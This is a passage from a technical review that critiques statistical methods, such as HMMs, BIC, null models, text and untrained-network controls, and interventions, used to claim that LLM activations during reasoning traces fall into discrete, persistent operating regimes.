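Lubana and colleagues also built Temporal Feature Analysis, a tool that splits each activation into a part that is predictable from the context and a part that is new. An attention layer compares the current activation with earlier ones and computes the predictable part as a weighted combination of those earlier activations. A sparse autoencoder then encodes the rest.

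In Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstructed activation's size but explained 11% to 17% of the variance on its own, compared with about 65% for the novel part. The predictable part is therefore large but changes little from one token to the next. It closely matched the low-frequency half of the activations' movement, and the novel part matched the high-frequency half.

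This makes the slow part an attractive target for an HMM, which would otherwise tend to sort tokens into types. The evidence on whether the slow part contains discrete states is mixed. In 50 synthetic stories with clearly marked events, the slow parts of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens came from the same event, and smaller events formed blocks inside larger ones. The events were abrupt by design, so these blocks show that the slow part can follow a sudden change in the text. In the openings of 1,000 chats, the slow part instead followed a smooth path from early to late tokens, with a gentle transition when the speaker changed.

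Segmenting only the slow part of the activations would not solve the stationarity problem and could make it worse. The slow part contains the smooth gradient from early to late tokens, so removing the fast part makes that gradient a larger share of the remaining variance. The averaging also creates persistence, as overlapping windows do, so one would have to run the trained tool on shuffled activations to measure how much it adds.

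It would make more sense to estimate the average trend with position from the training problems, subtract it, and segment what remains. This would also remove stages that every trace passes through once, but those do not count as operating regimes. The split is better suited to middle layers, because at layer 26 of Llama's 32 the novel part came to dominate during training.

### How BIC finds states in a smooth drift

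Suppose one quantity in the activations rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 200 steps, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 at each step. This process has no states. A Gaussian HMM with $K$ states does best by cutting the rise into $K$ roughly equal segments. The variance within a segment is then

$$\sigma_K^2 = 0.01 + \frac{1}{12K^2},$$

which is the noise plus the spread of the rise within that segment. Compared with a single state, the better fit raises the log-likelihood by $100\ln(\sigma_1^2/\sigma_K^2)$.

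Two penalties reduce this gain. Each of the $K-1$ switches lowers the log-likelihood by about $1 + \ln(200/K)$, because a switch is improbable in a chain that nearly always stays in its current state. The model also has $K^2+K$ parameters, and BIC, halved to put it on the same scale as the log-likelihood, adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 200 = 2.65$ for each one.

| States | Variance within a state | Gain in fit | Cost of switches | BIC penalty | Net gain |
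|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0933 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0308 | 110.8 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 94.6 |
| 3 | 0.0193 | 157.8 | 10.4 | 26.5 | 120.9 |
| 4 | 0.0152 | 181.4 | 14.7 | 47.7 | 119.0 |
| 5 | 0.0133 | 194.6 | 18.7 | 74.2 | 101.7 |

Three states score best, by a narrow margin. The table somewhat overstates how much switches lower the likelihood, because it counts only one possible time for each switch, while the likelihood sums over all of them. If this reduction were left out entirely, four states would score higher than three, by 133.7 to 131.3. BIC therefore selects three or four states even though the data has no discrete states.

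A stricter criterion does not help. Pohle and colleagues also tested the integrated completed likelihood, which replaces the likelihood in BIC with the joint probability of the data and the single best state sequence. In their simulations, it was much less prone to selecting surplus states. The table's calculation, which counts the full penalty for switching states, is approximately the same, and it still selects three states.

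More data makes the problem worse. The same calculation selects five or six states with ten traces that drift in the same way, and at least seven with a hundred. It selects six for a single trace that takes ten times as long to rise. Longer traces and a smooth drift would therefore be enough to produce an increase like the one Harrasse and colleagues found in two of their reasoning models.

The false states also look convincing. With three states, the average visit lasts 67 steps, and every trace passes through the same three states, so they recur across problems.

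The drift also makes switching appear to improve predictions. A single linear rule that predicts each value from the previous one has an $R^2$ of 0.80. Three rules, one for each third of the rise, reach 0.84, and five reach 0.87. These gains are about the size of those Harrasse and colleagues reported. They also found that the gain rises over the first few states and then levels off, and they take this as support for a small number of modes. The gain also levels off in the drift example, because each further split of the rise removes less of the remaining slope.

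### Null models and returns

Shuffling the steps cannot distinguish these false states from real ones. It shortens the average visit to one of three equally common states from 67 steps to 1.5, whether the signal drifted or jumped between three levels.

Shuffling can still show when persistence comes from one very common state. In Harrasse and colleagues' results for the Llama base model on MATH-500, shuffling shortened the average visit only from 3.91 sentences to 3.71, so sentence order contributed almost nothing to persistence.

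A null model that keeps the drift can expose the false states. In the example, a straight line with constant noise raises the log-likelihood by 223.4 over a single state at the cost of one extra parameter, for a net gain of 220.7. That is 100 more than the best HMM. Real traces don't rise in a straight line, so the comparison takes a few more steps:

1. Fit a model without discrete states to the training problems, such as a smooth trend with position plus a single linear dynamical system.
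2. Simulate as many traces as the real data contain, with the same lengths.
3. Run the whole segmentation on the simulated traces, including any learned encoder.
4. Compare the number of states, their persistence and the gain from switching with those from the real traces.

The linear dynamical system used as a baseline should have an unobserved continuous vector. A rule that predicts each activation only from the previous one is too weak a baseline when activations are noisy, as the example shows. A system with an unobserved vector can average over many earlier observations, and would come close to the highest possible $R^2$ of 0.89 without switching between discrete states.

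Recurrence, the second requirement for an operating regime, provides a separate check. A steady drift never returns to a state it has left, so counting returns within each trace would distinguish it from a chain that moves freely among its states. Noise near a border can produce brief false returns, so the count should include only visits of at least a few sentences. Smooth back-and-forth motion would also pass this check, but it has to cross the middle of its range to get from one end to the other. Direct jumps between distant states, with no activations in between, would therefore be much better evidence of discrete states.

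Jaca and colleagues made recurrence plots, which show returns to earlier states without requiring an HMM. A recurrence plot is a grid with time on both axes and a mark wherever the activations at two times are similar. Steady drift gives a band of constant width along the diagonal. Persistent states give square blocks along the diagonal, and a return to an earlier state gives another block away from it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they found blocks along the diagonal, with abrupt transitions that often coincided with a change of subject. They also found stripes, which indicate repeated passages through the same regions, when the model wrote lists or repeated a template. The blocks are the best evidence so far that some of the change is abrupt, but the analysis is visual, and the clearest returns came from the format of the text.

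Two examples from Harrasse and colleagues show why recurrence and separation need to occur together. On a GSM8K problem, the 14B base model moved back and forth among three nearby, poorly separated regions. The reasoning model started in a distinct cluster and moved through two others towards a compact final region, so its states were separated but did not clearly recur.

### What overlap does to measured persistence

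If two states overlap, an activation in the overlap could belong to either. Harrasse and colleagues give an upper limit on how often a decoder that knows the true parameters picks the wrong state $\hat z_t$:

$$P(\hat z_t \ne z_t) \le (K-1)\,e^{-B}$$

Here $B$ is the Bhattacharyya distance between the closest pair of states, averaged over the possible values of the preceding activation. For two Gaussian states with means $\mu_i, \mu_j$ and covariances $\Sigma_i, \Sigma_j$, and with $\bar\Sigma$ for the average of the two covariances, the distance is

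$$B_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top \bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\bar\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i||\Sigma_j|}}.$$

The first term measures how far apart the means are, and the second measures how much the covariances differ. If the covariances are equal and the means are $s$ standard deviations apart, then $B = s^2/8$.

Decoding errors break up long visits to a state. If the true chain stays in its state with probability $p$ and the decoder errs with probability $\varepsilon$, the decoded sequence stays with probability at least $p - 2\varepsilon$, because an error at either of two neighbouring steps can create a false switch. The table shows this effect for two equally common states with $p = 0.90$, if the decoder treats each step separately.

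| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Upper limit on errors | Actual errors | Measured persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.90 |

The limit is loose, and with five states at a distance of 2 it exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative. The last column matters more because it shows that two models whose states last equally long would have measured persistence of 0.69 and 0.86 if their states were 2 and 4 standard deviations apart. The gap is about as large between base and reasoning models with five states each (0.66 and 0.81). Reasoning training might therefore have made the states easier to tell apart without making them last longer.

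Overlap can also raise measured persistence. Forward-backward decoding uses neighbouring steps to classify ambiguous ones, which removes many isolated errors. If two states overlap completely, Viterbi decoding may assign the whole trace to one of them, giving a measured persistence of 1. The formula gives only a lower limit, so it doesn't imply that a better representation always raises the measured value.

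The error bound assumes that distinct states exist, so it cannot show whether they do. A better test is to project held-out activations onto the line between two state means and check for a gap by counting how many fall near the middle. The activations have to be held out because, in thousands of dimensions, a line chosen from the same data can separate almost any two groups. For two equally common Gaussian states with the same spread, the combined density dips halfway between the means only if they are more than 2 standard deviations apart. At 4 standard deviations, the density at the midpoint is 27% of its value at the means. In the drift example with three states, the fitted means are 2.4 standard deviations apart, which predicts a dip of only 8%, and the data have no dip.

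The groups of errors that Carson and Reisizadeh took as a sign of separate regimes do not establish that the activations gather in distinct places. Their histograms showed only the size of the errors, and long and short sentences could produce errors of different sizes without any such grouping in the activations.

### Surplus states and the comparison at five states

Surplus states lower persistence even when the true states are perfectly separated. Harrasse and colleagues prove this by constructing a larger model that fits exactly as well as the true one. They replace one state, $r$, with several clones that share its emission distribution. They divide transitions into $r$ among the clones in fixed proportions, and each clone leaves for the other states with the same probabilities as $r$ did. When the original chain would have stayed in $r$, the new one may move between clones, which lowers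 persistence without changing the distribution of activations.

Persistence does change. If $r$ occupies a share $\rho_r$ of the time and has self-transition probability $\gamma_{rr}$, and if a fraction $\delta$ of the moves within the group of clones return to the same clone, the drop is

$$\rho_r\,\gamma_{rr}\,(1-\delta).$$

For a state that occupies half the trace and has a self-transition probability of 0.9, the drop in persistence can be anything from almost zero to 0.45. The likelihood is the same throughout this range, so once a model has more states than the process that generated the data, its persistence is arbitrary.

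This theorem weakens the strongest evidence that states last longer in reasoning models, which comes from fitting five states to every model. With the number of states selected by BIC, the 1.5B and 14B base models had only about three effective states and their reasoning versions had more than five, so five is probably too many for these base models and about right for the reasoning models. Suppose a base model has three equally common states, each with a self-transition probability of 0.80, and a five-state fit splits two of them into pairs of clones, with the chain moving at random between the clones in each pair. The measured persistence falls from 0.80 to 0.53. This could have happened even though the base models used all five states evenly, because clones can share a state's occupancy equally.

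The Llama pair avoids the problem because both models used about 4.6 effective states. Persistence rose from 0.70 to 0.82. This is better evidence for longer visits than the comparison at five states, although it doesn't control for trace length or overlap.

Harrasse and colleagues also argue that persistence should drop sharply as soon as the number of states exceeds the true number, because clones first become possible there, and they report such a drop. The theorem shows that solutions with low persistence exist, but not that the fitting procedure will find one. The sharp drop still counts against pure drift, the simplest kind, which would lower persistence only slightly with each added state. In the drift example, the share of steps that stay in the same state falls from 0.990 with three states to 0.985 with four and 0.980 with five. However, a sharp drop could also come from an extra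 state that captures occasional outliers. If isolated outliers make up 5% of the steps, giving them their own state adds two switches per outlier and lowers persistence by about 0.10.

One remedy is to count only states that differ. Khalil and Leung (2026), in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models*, compute an effective number of states that discounts similar ones:

$$K_{\text{distinct}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} \rho_i\,\rho_j\,S_{ij}}$$

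Here $S_{ij}$ is 1 if states $i$ and $j$ have the same emissions and transitions, and close to 0 if they have little in common. Two identical states therefore count as one. Khalil and Leung fit models with more and more states and select the point where this count starts to grow more slowly. On a record of orders for Microsoft shares, BIC gave 30 states, the largest number they tried, and their method gave 15. Nobody knows the true number for that market, so the result shows only how much the two criteria can differ.

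The measure would also help to detect drift. If similarity depends only on the emissions, the three-state fit in the drift example has 2.1 distinct states and a six-state fit has 2.8. Doubling the number of states adds little because neighbouring segments overlap more. For reasoning traces, merging states above a chosen similarity before measuring persistence would make the comparison between base and reasoning models less sensitive to clones.

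### Whether the next state depends only on the present one

The Markov assumption in an HMM applies to the latent states, so a transformer's access to its whole context does not by itself violate it. Activations can depend on the distant past, as long as the current latent state carries everything from the past that affects the next latent state. A reasoning model probably violates this assumption in simple ways. For example, if it has already checked its answer, it may be less likely to check again when it returns to calculating. An HMM can represent this by splitting calculation into two states, one before the check and one after. This restores the Markov property, but the HMM then has more states and no longer returns to the same calculation state after a check.

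Jaca and colleagues tested how earlier tokens affect later ones by slightly perturbing the embeddings of a prompt and limiting attention to the most recent tokens. The software always chose the most probable token, so any difference between two runs came from the perturbation. With attention windows of intermediate length, the runs never diverged, because the perturbed prompt left the window while the generated text was still identical. With windows long enough to keep including the prompt, the runs eventually diverged, so early tokens can directly affect a much later choice. Distances between single activations were noisy and followed differences in meaning poorly, while distances between short sequences of consecutive activations followed them better. Jaca and colleagues conclude that one activation does not capture the model's full dynamical state, and they compare the model to a delay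 system, whose next step depends on a stretch of its past.

Harrasse and colleagues tested the Markov property on the decoded states. In a first-order chain with transition matrix $\Gamma$, the probabilities of moving from one state to another in two steps are given by $\Gamma^2$, a case of the Chapman-Kolmogorov relation. They counted the actual two-step transitions to get a matrix $\hat\Gamma^{(2)}$, and measured the mismatch as

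$$R = \frac{\lVert \Gamma^2 - \hat\Gamma^{(2)} \rVert}{\lVert \hat\Gamma^{(2)} \rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then compared this with the mismatch in randomly permuted sequences. Reasoning models had clearly smaller mismatches than the permuted sequences, and base models gave less consistent results.

The permuted sequences are a poor null model for this test because a sequence of independent states also satisfies the relation. If each state is drawn independently with fixed frequencies, every row of $\Gamma$, $\Gamma^2$ and the two-step matrix contains those frequencies. When both matrices are estimated from the permuted sequence, any mismatch is therefore sampling error. Real sequences can still have a smaller mismatch because persistent chains have less sampling error in their transition probabilities and a larger denominator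 in $R$. If $\Gamma$ comes from the original sequence, permutation creates a large mismatch by removing persistence. In both versions, a persistent sequence passes the test easily whether or not it is Markov.

For example, a sequence could alternate between two states, with every visit lasting exactly ten sentences. This is far from a first-order Markov chain, because a switch is impossible until the tenth sentence and then certain. The one-step probability of staying is 0.90, so the relation predicts that the state two sentences later is the same 82% of the time. The true figure is 80%, and the mismatch is only 0.03. Randomly permuting a trace of 100 sentences gives a typical mismatch of about 0.08 from sampling error alone, so the sequence passes the test. Over ten steps, however, a Markov chain predicts the same state 55% of the time, while the true figure is zero. Comparing predictions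 with counts over several lags, up to at least the length of a typical visit, would make the test much stricter.

The second test used BIC to compare first-order chains with second-order ones, in which the next state depends on the last two. The first-order chain had the better BIC in most runs on reasoning models. How informative this result is depends on the amount of data in each run. With five states, the second-order chain has 80 more parameters, so on 100 sentences it would have to raise the log-likelihood by 184, or 1.84 per sentence, to match the first-order chain's BIC. The largest possible improvement is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ per sentence, so the second-order chain would have the worse BIC even if it predicted every state perfectly. With 10,000 sentences, it would need an improvement of only 0.04 per sentence, and a better BIC for the first-order chain would be informative.

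Both tests are also biased towards a first-order chain, because the forward-backward algorithm used a first-order transition matrix to decode the states. Comparing how well first- and second-order models predict held-out activations would avoid this bias, since it does not treat the decoded states as data.

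## Whether the states come from the model or from the text

The text of a reasoning trace already has stages. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to sort 410,991 sentences from 15 models into eight stages, such as analysing, exploring, implementing and verifying, using only the text. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 86% of the sentences in a test set. Each stage had its own vocabulary, with words like "suspect" and "maybe" in exploration and variable names in implementation. In reasoning models, analysis declined over the trace, implementation peaked in the middle and verification increased towards the end. These models also cycled repeatedly among exploring, monitoring and verifying.

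An HMM fitted to activations that only encoded these words would therefore have states that persist and recur. The states would also differ between ordinary and reasoning models, because the models write different text. Exploration made up 14% of QwQ-32B's tokens and about 1% of Qwen-2.5-32B's.

The text determines the model's activations, so they contain no information that is missing from the text. The important question is how much processing it takes to recover the states from the text. If word counts or an untrained network give the same segmentation, the states are not evidence of what the model has learned. If another trained model gives the same segmentation when it reads the trace, the states reflect what any competent reader can infer. The states would be specific to the model that wrote the trace only if none of these methods could reproduce them.

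### Small transformers trained on a known HMM

Nobody knows the true latent states behind ordinary text. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences from an HMM with four states and six symbols. The transition matrix was the same in all three cases tested, but how clearly the symbols identified the state varied. In the easy case, three of the states produced their most common symbol at least 72% of the time. In the medium case, those three shares ranged from 35% to 65%, and in the hard case no state produced any symbol more than 25% of the time.

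There were five training runs for each case, 15 in total. Each transformer had two layers and activations of 64 numbers, and it trained on sequences of 40 symbols until its predictions were almost as good as the best possible ones. X then grouped the activations with K-means, which finds cluster centres and ignores the order of the data, so the states did not come from a fitted HMM. K-means received the correct number of states, and X used the true labels to match clusters to states. Counting moves between clusters in new sequences gave an estimated transition matrix, which X compared with the true one:

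$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_{jk}\,\ln\frac{\gamma_{jk}}{\hat\gamma_{jk}}$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate that gives every transition a probability of 0.25 scores 0.37, so a score near 0.37 means the clusters recovered nothing.

| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
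| Last four symbols | 1.032 | 0.964 | 0.779 |
| Trained network, shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy case, an untrained network with the same architecture does practically as well as the trained one. If we compared the trained network only with the shuffled and random labels, this case would look like a clear success. The untrained network gives each symbol its own random vector, which the residual stream carries up through the layers, so its activations are a scrambled record of the recent text.

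In the easy case, a simple rule that needs no network would score slightly better than the trained network. The rule labels each position with the state that most often produces the latest symbol. With the benchmark's probabilities, the transitions between these labels would score about 0.10. In the medium case, no symbol comes most often from the fourth state, so the rule never assigns that state. Training improved the score there in all five runs, by 0.049 on average, which is the benchmark's best evidence that a network can learn something about the states.

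The failure in the hard case is weak evidence about the network, because even an ideal observer would name the current state correctly only 38% of the time, and always guessing the most common state would be right about 37% of the time.

K-means on the last four symbols scored much worse than random labels, but these scores are misleading because the symbols do contain the relevant information. In all three cases, a linear regression on the same four symbols recovered the ideal observer's beliefs at least as well as a regression on the trained network's activations. K-means made poor use of this information, probably because each symbol moves through four slots as the window slides and the clusters reflected which slot a symbol was in. A text control can therefore fail because of how it represents the text.

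The regression recovered the beliefs about as well from the untrained network as from the trained one. Belief geometry in activations therefore doesn't alone show that training produced it.

X also tested whether the order of the decoded states mattered. Knowing the previous state reduced the average surprise at the next one by 0.104 nats in the easy case, 0.032 in the medium case and almost nothing in the hard case. A second transition matrix gave a similar decline, though X reports no untrained control for it.

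### Swapping activations and forcing states

In one intervention, X replaced an activation with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. In the easy case, the change was 0.009 when both activations were in the same decoded state and 0.236 when they were in different states. This gap fell to 0.072 in the medium case and 0.002 in the hard case.

A gap of this kind can arise without discrete states. K-means groups similar activations, which generally lead to similar predictions, even if the clusters just divide a continuum. A fairer test would compare pairs of activations that are equally far apart, some pairs within one cluster and others across a border.

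In the other intervention, which has a more precise target, X replaced an activation with the average for a chosen state and compared the network's prediction with that state's true symbol probabilities.

| Activation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Average for the chosen state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Average for a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

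In the easy and medium cases, only the correct average moved the prediction towards the target. In the hard case, a wrong average worked equally well, so apparently any average activation would have helped. The remaining distance of 0.323 in the easy case is partly expected. The network predicts each symbol before seeing it, and no state persists with a probability above 0.7, so its activations never need to represent certainty about the current state. Even an observer who knew that the previous state was state 1 would make a prediction about 0.18 away from that state's target.

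These results show that the clusters matter for the next prediction, but not that they control how a sequence develops. The label for the activations suggests that they come from the output of the last layer, where a change at one position can affect later positions only through the symbol the network outputs. X intervened at only one position in each sequence. The states are also not metastable, since visits last only 1.3 to 3.3 steps on average.

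X does not extend the findings to large models, and a two-layer network with six symbols is a poor guide to models of that size and complexity. The untrained control is still directly relevant to reasoning traces, because a reasoning stage that lasts ten sentences provides far more textual evidence of its identity than one symbol does. A reasoning trace may well resemble the easy case, in which untrained activations were sufficient.

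Some evidence points to the same problem in real language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. The features from both received similar automated interpretability scores. The scores fell close to chance when random vectors replaced the token embeddings, which suggests that much of what made the features interpretable came from the text.

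### Taxonomies of reasoning sentences

Several groups have looked for kinds of reasoning sentence without defining the kinds in advance. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, averaged the activations over each sentence in traces from nine reasoning models. They then trained very small sparse autoencoders with 5 to 50 features, allowing at most three to be active in a sentence. A language model wrote a title and description for each feature based on the sentences that belonged to it. The quality of the taxonomies levelled off at about 10 to 20 categories.

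To check the automatic labels, a human annotator labeled 15 categories from one model without seeing them. Eight labels matched, six matched in part and one did not. Where the labels differed, the annotator tended to describe the subject matter, while the language model described a mental operation. For one category, the human wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the language model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". If both labels fit the sentences, the category could just as easily be a topic as a way of reasoning.

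Venhoff and colleagues also retrained one autoencoder five times from different random seeds. On average, 93% of the features had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. However, they found elsewhere that the feature vectors within an autoencoder were nearly parallel, with similarities close to 1. If that was also true of the retrained autoencoder, almost any two features would have passed the threshold, and the 93% would be weaker evidence that training finds the same features each time. Subtracting the average activation first would make the test more demanding.

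Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, took activations at the line break after each step in the traces of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. That token is always the same, so it cannot explain differences between steps, although the preceding words still can. The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably but were more distinct from everything else. Other clusters separated long responses from short ones.

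None of these taxonomies uses sentence order, so they do not show that the categories persist. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* interpreted its clusters by reading the steps in them and then checked the interpretations against each cluster's average position in the trace, but a cluster that represented only position would also pass that check.

Position and wording also complicate the evidence that each numbered step has its own region. Sun and colleagues argue that if activations just before each step marker represented only that a marker was coming, they would cluster together. But the earlier markers are in the context, so a network can identify the step from the last number. Even the second step was almost perfectly identifiable by layer 2, before the network had done much processing.

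### How much word counts explain

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison with text so far. The researchers used GPT-5 to divide traces into chunks and label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deducing or doing arithmetic. They then trained classifiers to recognise the operation from the activations, from word counts or from the chunk's position in the trace. The table gives the average AUC.

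| Model | Position | Word counts | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

For Qwen3-8B, classifying from word counts gives 80% of the improvement over chance that activations give, and position alone gives half. Jeong and colleagues confirmed the remaining advantage in several ways. The activation classifier for Qwen3-8B still had an AUC of 0.919 on chunks with vocabulary typical of a different operation. When the same token occurred in two operations, such as recall and deduction, its activations were similar in early layers but different in the middle layers.

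Activations therefore encode more than the words in a chunk, but word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore word order and everything outside the chunk, while activations can reflect the entire trace up to that point. When Jeong and colleagues blocked attention from the first token of a chunk to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for the operation weakened, so some of the activations' advantage comes from earlier text that the word counts left out. The labels also came from a model that read only the text, so a good enough reader must be able to recover them from the text alone.

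### Reasoning features and surface cues

Reasoning vocabulary can also mislead searches for sparse features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, although the threshold for counting an effect was low.

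For the features that didn't respond, another language model tried to write counterexamples. It produced ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. In an idealised sparse autoencoder with perpendicular features, a penalty of $\lambda$ on total strength subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each feature and sets anything smaller to zero. Take $\lambda = 0.5$ and suppose that reasoning text contains a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait". The autoencoder keeps the cue at a strength of 0.75. Suppose the reasoning has the same total strength, but spread over 100 directions because it takes a different form each time. Its strength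 along each direction is typically about 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25, so the autoencoder discards nearly all of the reasoning, keeping at most 1.4% of its squared size.

The test was strict, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a feature that responded to both reasoning and wording would fail. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. An HMM state combines many features, so it could capture such information, or it could just be a collection of cues. Testing the states with counterexamples would help to distinguish these possibilities. If inserting "wait" mid-calculation makes the decoder switch to the checking state, or if a paraphrase with the same steps changes the sequence of states, the states depend on wording.

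### Metastability as variation in synchrony

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, borrowed a different measure of metastability from neuroscience, which does not look for discrete states. They recorded 128 coordinates of GPT-2-medium's activations while it wrote 256 tokens. They filtered each coordinate to keep fluctuations with periods of about 7 to 20 tokens and computed its phase $\theta_i(t)$, its position in the cycle. The synchrony among $N$ coordinates is

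$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_i(t)}\right|,$$

which is 1 when all the phases agree and close to 0 when they are scattered. Their measure of metastability, $M$, is the standard deviation of $R(t)$ over time. A high value is supposed to mean that the coordinates keep moving in and out of step.

GPT-2 wrote 15 texts under each of five conditions. In the first, it answered prompts that required explanation or proof. In the second, it repeated a word or phrase. In the other three, it answered the first kind of prompt with very random sampling, with attention heads removed, or with noise added to its weights. The average $M$ was 0.041 in the first condition and between 0.039 and 0.040 in the others.

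One would expect these values from unrelated coordinates. For $N$ independent random phases, the standard deviation of $R$ is about $\sqrt{(4-\pi)/(4N)}$, which is 0.041 for 128 coordinates. The measurements therefore provide no evidence of coordination, whether steady or intermittent. Repeating the analysis with each coordinate shifted by a different random interval would show whether any of the five conditions differs from this baseline.

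Ugail and Howard combined $M$ with a measure of long-range correlation into one index. The index was highest for the reasoning prompts (0.411) and lowest for repetition (−0.575). After correction for multiple comparisons, the reasoning prompts differed significantly only from the very random sampling. The printed statistics are also inconsistent, since the standard errors imply a $t$ value of about 7.9 for reasoning against repetition, but the paper gives 2.48.

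Even a reliable difference between conditions would have come from the text. The researchers damaged only blocks 20 to 23 and recorded from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. The damage could affect these earlier blocks only by changing which tokens the model wrote. The other conditions changed the prompt or the sampling, so the recorded part of the network had the same weights in all five, and the study in effect compared its responses to five kinds of text. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that the conditions differ in vocabulary, predictability and repetition, and recommend matching the texts in future work.

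### Other readers of the same trace

An experiment on logic problems shows how much the choice of control can matter. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the rest contained one altered detail. The model always answered yes, but a linear classifier could separate valid from invalid conclusions using the model's activations, even for types of argument absent from the training data.

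| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations of Qwen3-0.6B | 0.964 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Embeddings from an unrelated text encoder | 0.642 |
| Activations of Phi-3.5-mini reading the same problems | 0.990 |

A model from another family contained the same information as Qwen in an even clearer form, so the classifier had found something that a competent reader can work out from the problem, rather than a state peculiar to Qwen. Without that comparison, the first three rows would suggest that the information was specific to Qwen. Working it out did require real processing, since the classifier was close to chance in the first four layers and reached 0.95 by layer 16. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for correctness. A separate language model, fine-tuned to read the same tokens, predicted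 whether answers would be right about as well as a classifier on the original model's activations.

The strongest apparent counterexample lacks this control. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used activations at the first reasoning step to predict whether Qwen2.5-3B would reach the correct answer. The AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the step's word frequencies. They conclude that the model conceals its errors. But the activations also reflect the problem, which the word frequencies left out, so the classifier that used activations may mostly detect harder problems, as early predictions did in He and colleagues' study. Another model that read the problem and the first step might predict the outcome as well as Qwen's activations do.

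A convincing study of reasoning traces would need three comparisons, all with the same sampling points, number of components, number of states and random restarts:

- **An unrelated text encoder.** It should receive each sentence together with the text before it, because activations reflect the entire context. A second version with each sentence alone would show how much the context contributes.
- **An untrained network.** It should have the same architecture and several random initialisations. One version should keep the trained token embeddings, to separate what the vocabulary contributes from what the layers compute.
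- **Another trained model reading the trace.** A model from a different family shows which states any good reader would have. For a reasoning model, its own base model is just as important.

Researchers should then measure how much the decoded sequences agree beyond what position alone would produce. Two segmentations that both divide every trace into a beginning, middle and end will match closely even if they share nothing else.

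Having Harrasse and colleagues' base models read the reasoning models' traces would also help explain why states seem to last longer in reasoning models. If the base models' states lasted just as long on those traces, the difference would come from how reasoning models write. If their states were still shorter, the difference would come from the weights.

States that every reader shares could still matter to the model, because a model writing a solution has to keep track of where it is in that solution. One could test whether the model's own states add anything by stopping a trace after a given sentence, having the model continue it many times, and using the states to predict whether the next sentence will be a calculation, a check or an answer. If the model's own state predicts this no better than the states from the text encoder and the other readers, there is no reason to prefer segmenting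 its activations to segmenting its text.

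## Whether changing the state changes the model's behaviour

The last requirement for an operating regime is that imposing a state changes what the language model writes in the predicted way. Researchers describe evidence as "causal" when they shuffle labels inside the fitted statistical model, use the states to choose among the language model's outputs, or change the network's activations while it runs. Only changing the activations can show that a state affects behaviour. Harrasse and colleagues did all three, but their experiment on activations has the weakest controls.

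### Shuffling labels in the fitted model

In their state-swap test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the linear rules from the fitted switching model but randomly reassigned them to the states 50 times. They then compared the average $R^2$ with that of the original assignment. Predictions became much worse for every model and benchmark, especially in later layers. They conclude that the states are distinct modes, not arbitrary clusters.

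The language model does not run during this test, so the result is not evidence about its behaviour. The result also does not show that the states are discrete, because a signal without discrete states can easily pass. In the earlier example of a signal that drifts steadily from 0 to 1, three rules, one for each third of the rise, reach an $R^2$ of 0.84. Assigning those rules at random lowers $R^2$ to 0.41 on average, because the rule for the bottom of the rise predicts badly at the top.

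### Choosing among partial solutions

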